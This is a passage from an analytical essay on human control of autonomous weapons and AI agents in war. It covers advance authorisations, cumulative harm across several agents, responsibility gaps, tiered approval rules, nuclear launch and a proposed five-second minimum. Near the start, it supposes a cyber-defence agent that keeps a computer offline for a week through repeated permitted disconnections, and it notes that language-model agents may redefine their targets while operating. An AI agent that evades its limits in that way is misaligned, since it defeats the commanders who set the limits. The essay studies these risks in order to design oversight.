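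That remedy works well for some limits. If the headquarters' network equipment blocks every outside connection from the cyber-defence agent, the agent cannot log in to a foreign server, whatever its model outputs. A separate component can also stop a munition at a boundary or at a set time if it has its own reliable position and clock. That component cannot confirm that a truck is military unless it has a better way of recognising trucks than the weapon does. Outside enforcement is therefore strongest for the limits that were easiest to write, and applying the definition of the target still depends on the model.

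### When harmless steps add up

Oktenli also warns that checking each action separately can miss the harm caused by a sequence of actions. The cyber-defence agent is allowed to disconnect any listed computer for an hour. If it disconnects the same computer again each time the hour ends, it can keep that computer offline for a week without taking a forbidden action. The authorisation should therefore limit total time offline as well as the length of each disconnection.

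The limit of 20 computers is also cumulative, but it applies regardless of what the computers do. Disconnecting twenty laptops in a training room may hardly matter, while disconnecting two servers that back each other up could stop fuel deliveries to every unit in the region, even though losing either one alone would be harmless. A rule against taking both offline would prevent this, but someone has to know that the servers depend on each other, and organisations often discover such dependencies only when something breaks.

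The problem grows when several systems share a task. Three agents that may each disconnect 20 computers can together disconnect 60. Under the scheme that Hepworth and colleagues propose, a machine may also divide its mission among other machines. The commander's limit therefore has to cover the whole group, and every agent must check a shared count before it acts. At the airbase, three neighbouring batteries might each jam a narrow band for a few minutes, which is acceptable for any one of them, but together they could cut off the village's emergency calls for most of the night.

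Commanders can reduce this risk by limiting outcomes as well as actions. For example, they can require that the village always has a working phone signal and have someone measure it. But they can set such limits only for harms that somebody has thought of, so this premise depends on foresight. It fails most easily for agents that can combine many kinds of action.

### Who answers when it goes wrong

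Suppose the airbase battery stays within its limits and shoots down the clinic's courier drone, and the wreckage kills a farmer. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible for such deaths. He held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the killing in it. The designers could not predict what an autonomous weapon would do and may have warned its users of this. The commander did not choose the target and could not control the choice. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Writers call this lack of a responsible person a "responsibility gap", a phrase Drinkall credits to Andreas Matthias (2004).

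In Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", by contrast, someone does get blamed, but unfairly. At the airbase that would probably be the supervisor, who was nearest the machine and had a screen, a stop button and perhaps four seconds to press it. The two objections are compatible, because an institution under pressure may blame someone unfairly when it isn't obvious who deserves the blame.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. Deveraux agrees that people remain responsible for starting the mission. This answers the claim that nobody was involved, but Sparrow's argument is about whether it is fair to blame them. Everyone in the chain may have decided reasonably, and taking part does not make any of them culpable.

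Command responsibility closes some of the gap. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing a breach and did not take feasible steps to stop it. The rule is hard to apply to machines because it presupposes a human subordinate who commits a wrong. However, a commander can be directly responsible for ordering an attack in knowing disregard of the danger to civilians, and a written authorisation is good evidence of what the commander knew. If the battery had already fired at two courier drones that week and the commander renewed the same limits, the commander would find it hard to claim surprise. Deveraux's incident database would make it harder for commanders to claim ignorance of a fault that other units had reported.

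States are also responsible under Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The farmer's family would not have to prove which officer was at fault. But if everyone had taken feasible precautions and the death was an accident, there may have been no violation, and the state might owe nothing. Compensation also does not meet the demand that a person account for the death, which is Sparrow's main concern.

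Duties on developers address faults that no commander could have found. Such duties could require a supplier to test the battery against courier drones, disclose how often it confuses them with attack drones, and help investigators after an incident. American law gives suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This rule encourages contractors to disclose dangers they know about but gives them less reason to look for others.

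Together, the replies leave a much smaller gap than Sparrow described. A developer who hid the error rate is at fault, and so is a commander who knew the rate and never asked the clinic about its flights. A supervisor who had a minute's warning and ignored it bears some blame, unless the commander had set one person to watch 40 screens. That leaves the rare error that careful people knew might happen and accepted. The commander who accepted that risk can at least be made to explain why it was worth taking, but only if the authorisation was narrow enough for anyone to estimate it.

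### When an authorisation is too broad to be a decision

An order to "destroy enemy forces in the province until further notice" specifies a target, an area and a period. A commander who gives it to a brigade has made a real decision, because hundreds of soldiers will make the remaining ones. If the commander gives it to a fleet of autonomous drones instead, no person considers whether to attack near a market or how many bystander deaths would be justified to destroy a fuel truck.

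Agents based on language models can act on a loosely worded goal, which makes it tempting to give them orders in advance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that the features that make these agents attractive to armed forces, including initiative, interpretation and a changing memory, also displace human judgment. With an older weapon, someone would need to specify what counts as an enemy vehicle, but an agent can decide this for itself and may change its definition while operating. The paper considers banning the use of such agents for combining intelligence data and managing battles, but rejects a ban as unrealistic and discusses ways to reduce the risk instead.

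Deveraux would redefine the loop to include every consideration in a weapon's design and use, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Every weapon would then count as under human control, so his definition does not show how much a person has decided or at what point an authorisation becomes empty.

A more useful test resembles the one for individual approval, which is effective only if the approver would have refused a wrong proposal. An advance authorisation is a decision if the commander can say what the system will probably attack, what the worst likely harm is and why that harm is acceptable, and would have set narrower limits if the answers had been worse. The airbase commander can do this when the authorisation covers small drones for three nights, but could do little more than guess if it covered every aircraft in the country for six months.

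Limits that never affect what the system does are another warning sign. A two-day time limit does not constrain a munition with fuel for 40 minutes, and a boundary that encloses the whole front excludes very little. A staff can test each limit by simulating the planned mission with and without it and checking whether the strikes differ.

Even a narrow authorisation can become a formality if people renew it out of habit. The cyber-defence agent's authorisation expires after 30 days so that somebody will reconsider it, but an officer who renews it every month without looking at what the agent disconnected is no longer deciding anything. Neither is a commander who routinely approves breaches after the event, as in the story of the detour. It would be better to make each renewal depend on a short review of the system's actions, mistakes and any change in its surroundings, and to let the authorisation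 lapse if nobody has time for the review.

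## Which decisions can keep individual human approval

When an authorisation lapses, a person has to approve each action again or the system has to stop. A bomber crew that waits half an hour for approval usually loses little, but a ship that waits with a missile 20 seconds away may sink. A single rule for both would either endanger the ship or let software bomb buildings that an officer had time to check. The essay in The Cipher Brief therefore calls for frameworks that separate reversible from irreversible actions, contained from uncontained effects, and narrow from broad consequences. But its two examples, patching and lethal targeting, are extremes, and many military decisions fall between them.

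### Five ways to sort a decision

A tiered rule sorts decisions into groups and requires a different form of human control for each. Five criteria matter most:

- Time available: how long a person has between receiving enough information to judge the action and the last moment at which it would still work.
- Number of decisions: how many actions each qualified person would have to approve in that time.
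- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm as well as the action. An engineer can restore a hospital's power but cannot revive a patient who died during the outage.
- Spread of effects: whether the effects stay within places and systems that the user controls or has examined.
- People as targets: whether the user aims at people or only at equipment. People's legal status can change within seconds.

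The time available and the number of decisions determine whether staff can approve each one individually. The remaining criteria determine how much harm a wrong action could do if nobody approved it. The difficult cases are too fast to approve and too dangerous to automate. Sometimes the answer is not to act, as when a navy decides not to send autonomous boats to hunt swimmers. That option doesn't remove the need for fast decisions when an enemy fires missiles at the navy's ships.

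Some bills in Congress already use tiers. One, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The defense secretary could waive the restriction on lethal force for a specific system, for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban.

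A bill text from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) sorts decisions mainly by subject. Its "high-consequence" category includes nuclear command, intelligence support to lethal targeting, cyber operations and decision support in time-sensitive operations. Subject is easy to recognise but is a crude criterion, since patching a mail server and blacking out a city could both count as cyber operations. The bill treats urgency as a reason for more scrutiny, whereas the waiver in Directive 3000.09 treats it as a reason for less.

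### Nuclear launch

The case for individual approval is strongest for nuclear launch. Most presidents never have to make the decision, so volume is no reason to automate it, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House (*Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

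The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and the published sentence does not define "human control". A president who approved a launch within a minute because a computer reported incoming missiles would comply. A leader who ordered machines to retaliate if an attack killed him might also claim to comply, because a human would have made the decision in advance. A rule requiring a living person to approve each launch would forbid such an order.

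American rules on nuclear use rest largely on practice and stated policy. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to consent. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such decisions. These commitments are weaker than a prohibition, and a new administration can replace a posture review.

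The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 text would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a prohibition that members of both parties had sought in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. Unlike the draft's rule on other lethal force, this ban makes no exception for uses that involve appropriate human judgment.

The prohibition covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. The Arms Control Association points out that the committee left out Gillibrand's June proposal to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. The quoted wording also would not prevent AI from interpreting the satellite data used to warn a president that an attack has begun.

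Short warning times make that information especially important. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Officers need some of that time to assess the warning and reach the president, and launch crews need some to carry out an order. A president who wanted to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them might have less than ten minutes to decide. That is enough time to approve or refuse a launch, but not to investigate much beyond the sensor data. If AI has merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the president may also lack the independent check that helped Petrov recognise a false alarm.

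A government could automate retaliation so that an enemy could not prevent it by killing the president first. But a false alarm could then start the war that the threat of retaliation is meant to deter. It would be safer to give the president more time to decide. Submarines at sea can survive a first strike and fire much later, so a president need not respond to a warning at once unless the plan is to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Being ready to fire those missiles quickly may discourage an enemy from attacking them, but it is a choice that creates much of the time pressure.

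### The five-second minimum

For faster and more frequent decisions, a law could require a minimum time for human judgment. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains where the figure comes from. People build awareness of a situation by first noticing what is there, then working out what it means, and then predicting what will happen next. Research on drivers who take back control from an automated car found that they need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness. Extra time improves their understanding, but less so after about seven seconds. Five seconds is halfway between those two times. For an upper bound, ARI cites research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds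 late made people significantly worse at telling friendly forces from enemies.

This evidence supports having a minimum time more strongly than it supports setting that minimum at five seconds. A driver can see the relevant cars through the windscreen, but the naval officer in ARI's opening example has a screen showing an attack boat with a 94% confidence score. She has to find out whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat came from it, which she is unlikely to do in five seconds. The research on late updates measured the effect of old information, not of thinking for longer, so it does not show that a ten-second decision based on live information would be worse.

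The Patriot air-defence system's record suggests that ARI's five-second minimum may be too short. The operator had less than ten seconds to decide before the battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003. ARI argues that automatic and manual modes do not differ meaningfully in such a short window. If so, five seconds is also too short for approval to work. ARI concedes that its minimum might not have prevented the accident and describes it as a precondition for judgment that commanders could extend.

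More time alone might not have prevented the later Patriot accident. After the Tornado was lost, the army kept launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. A tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the change triggered an automatic engagement. He either did not know that this would happen or forgot under pressure. Individual approval therefore needs its own command, which does nothing except approve the engagement.

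Under the proposed five-second minimum, one officer could lawfully approve 12 strikes a minute, or 1,000 in about 83 minutes. The proposal exempts systems for which any delay would be too long, such as C-RAM guns and two systems that protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, Trophy and Iron Fist. Commanders could waive the minimum for other missions if they notified Congress.

The proposal's greater effect may be to make commanders justify removing the human. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the legal default, so a commander would need an exemption or a waiver to do so. A statute would have to make clear that a lack of response counts as refusal. Otherwise a weapon could announce its target, wait five seconds and fire while nobody was watching.

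The main objection to a legal minimum delay is that opponents won't observe one. ARI accepts that five seconds would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. It replies that American forces already work with delayed data, and that even the fast Aegis and Patriot systems leave a supervisor a few seconds to intervene. But forces try to reduce those delays, and an adversary would gain from any delay the law added.

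How much the adversary gains depends on the engagement. A five-second wait hardly matters in a strike on a building that officers have studied for weeks. But if two uncrewed boats detect each other at the same moment, the one that can fire after one second will probably beat the one that must wait five. A legislature could exempt fights between uncrewed machines away from civilians, where a mistake would mostly destroy equipment, and keep the minimum wait for attacks on people and crewed vehicles.

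Neither chamber appears close to adopting a minimum. The Senate criteria that the Arms Control Association lists do not include one, and ARI complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did not strengthen human control of autonomous weapons at all.

### Six cases

The table applies the five criteria to six decisions. The entries describe typical cases, and an unusual one may belong in a different tier.

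| Decision | Time available | Number | Reversible? | Spread of effects | People as targets? | Human decision it could bear | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Minutes under attack, otherwise longer | Very few | No | Possibly global | Often, at least in effect | Individual approval without exception | Whether the president can check the warning |
| Planned strike on a building | Hours to months | Up to hundreds a day | No | The building and its surroundings | Often the people inside | Individual approval, with a fresh check before the strike | Whether commanders will supply enough reviewers |
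| Missile defence | Seconds | Many in a burst | No | Usually local, including debris | No | Advance authorisation, with a supervisor | How to avoid shooting down aircraft |
| Drone that loses its link | Seconds to minutes before contact ends | One per drone, with many drones | No | Usually local | Depends on the mission | Individual approval before the link fails, or narrow advance authorisation against equipment | Whether jamming should stop the drone or free it |
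| Patching one's own network | Minutes to days | Possibly thousands | Usually | Contained if the system is isolated | No | Advance authorisation for low-risk systems, individual approval for critical ones | Which systems are really isolated |
| Disabling foreign infrastructure | Usually days to months | Few | Often unknown | Wide and hard to predict | Rarely, but people may depend on it | Individual approval of each damaging effect | How much one approval may cover |

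Time pressure and the number of decisions favour automation most clearly in missile defence. They give little reason to automate attacks on foreign infrastructure, which hackers may prepare for months. The Cipher Brief's argument about urgent patches is not evidence that an officer would lack the time to approve a cyberattack intended to cause a blackout.

It is harder to say whether drone strikes can keep individual human approval, because an enemy can cut a drone's link to its operator at any moment. An army could have a drone that loses its link abort, continue to a target the operator has already approved, or search for a new one. If drones always abort, an enemy can easily protect itself by jamming them. But if they search for new targets instead, an enemy could trigger a search when civilians are nearby.

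The weapons analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by ARI, argues that people can often authorise targets without much delay because they do not have to steer the weapon. Letting a drone continue to its approved target is a reasonable default when the remaining flight is short. Searching for a new target makes the drone an autonomous weapon, so an army should allow it only under a narrow advance authorisation to attack military equipment.

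### Unknown reversibility

People often learn whether they can undo an action only after trying. Engineers may be able to remove a faulty patch from a server, but not if the patch has also damaged the backups. For patches, a simple comparison shows how much this uncertainty matters. Human review is worth the delay if:

chance of a fault × reviewer's catch rate × harm from the fault > chance of an attack during the review × harm from the attack

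Suppose one patch in 200 is faulty, the reviewer catches 60% of faults, and attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in during the review. On an isolated test server, a faulty patch causes one unit of harm and a break-in causes ten. Review prevents 0.003 units of expected harm, but the delay adds 0.01, so the owner should install the patch without waiting for review.

Now suppose that, unknown to the owner, the server also forwards calls to an ambulance service. A faulty patch and a break-in might each cause 100 units of harm. Review would prevent 0.3 units of expected harm and add 0.1, so the owner should wait for it. The code and the reviewer have not changed, but the owner has put the server in the wrong tier. These numbers are invented, but no tiered rule can avoid this kind of mistake, because somebody has to assign the decision to a tier before knowing all its effects.

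An armed force can reduce the risk by treating an action as irreversible until someone has reversed it on a realistic copy. This is practical for the force's own servers, many of which engineers can duplicate, but much harder for a foreign power grid, because planners seldom know every machine connected to it. An attack on the grid would therefore usually stay in the strictest tier.

### Exceptions for urgency

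Any workable rule needs an exception for real emergencies, but a commander can describe many situations as emergencies. ARI's exemption for defence against incoming munitions has a fairly clear boundary, because the target is a projectile in flight and its speed and distance determine the time available. An exemption for any "defensive" action would be much looser. A commander could apply it first to missiles, then to boats that might fire them, and then to launch sites on shore.

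A rule on automatic fire should depend on the time available as well as the type of target. An uncrewed boat packed with explosives is in effect a slow missile, and on radar it may look like a crewed boat. At 40 knots, or about 20 metres a second, either would take 200 seconds to cover four kilometres. That is usually enough time for a person to decide whether to fire, even if nobody knows which kind of boat it is. A rule that allowed automatic fire only when the measured time was too short for approval would still require a person's approval here, while an exemption for "explosive boats" might not.

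Waivers can also become routine. The bill that Congress Docket summarises would require the secretary to certify extraordinary circumstances in writing to the defence committees. But the waiver is renewable, and the summary mentions no limit on renewals, so a weapon could operate under successive waivers for its whole service life. Congress could cap the number of renewals, or require a vote after the first so that someone outside the Pentagon has to consider whether circumstances are still extraordinary.

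### Urgency that commanders create

A commander can also cause the shortage of time that justifies removing the human. Assigning one reviewer to 1,000 targets leaves only seconds to review each. Sending drones into a known jamming area without a relay aircraft to maintain contact will probably leave operators unable to approve new targets. In both cases, approval is impossible during the operation only because of decisions made in planning.

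Many jurisdictions deny the criminal defence of necessity to people who recklessly caused the emergency, and a tiered rule could use a similar test. Before an operation, someone outside the planning team would check whether more reviewers, a later start or better communications would make individual approval possible without an unacceptable military disadvantage. If so, the commander could not use the urgency exception.

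Commanders can reasonably argue that speed is often a legitimate aim. Striking many missile launchers at once can prevent an enemy from firing back and may save lives, so it would be foolish to require commanders to spread those strikes over a week so that one lawyer could keep up. Officers can review fixed targets beforehand, though, because surprise requires only the strikes to be simultaneous.

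That solution does not work for mobile launchers that appear only after the fighting starts. The commander has to either accept that some will escape during the review or authorise attacks in advance within limits narrow enough to judge. Planners usually know before the first strike that mobile launchers may appear, so they have time to make that choice and record who made it.
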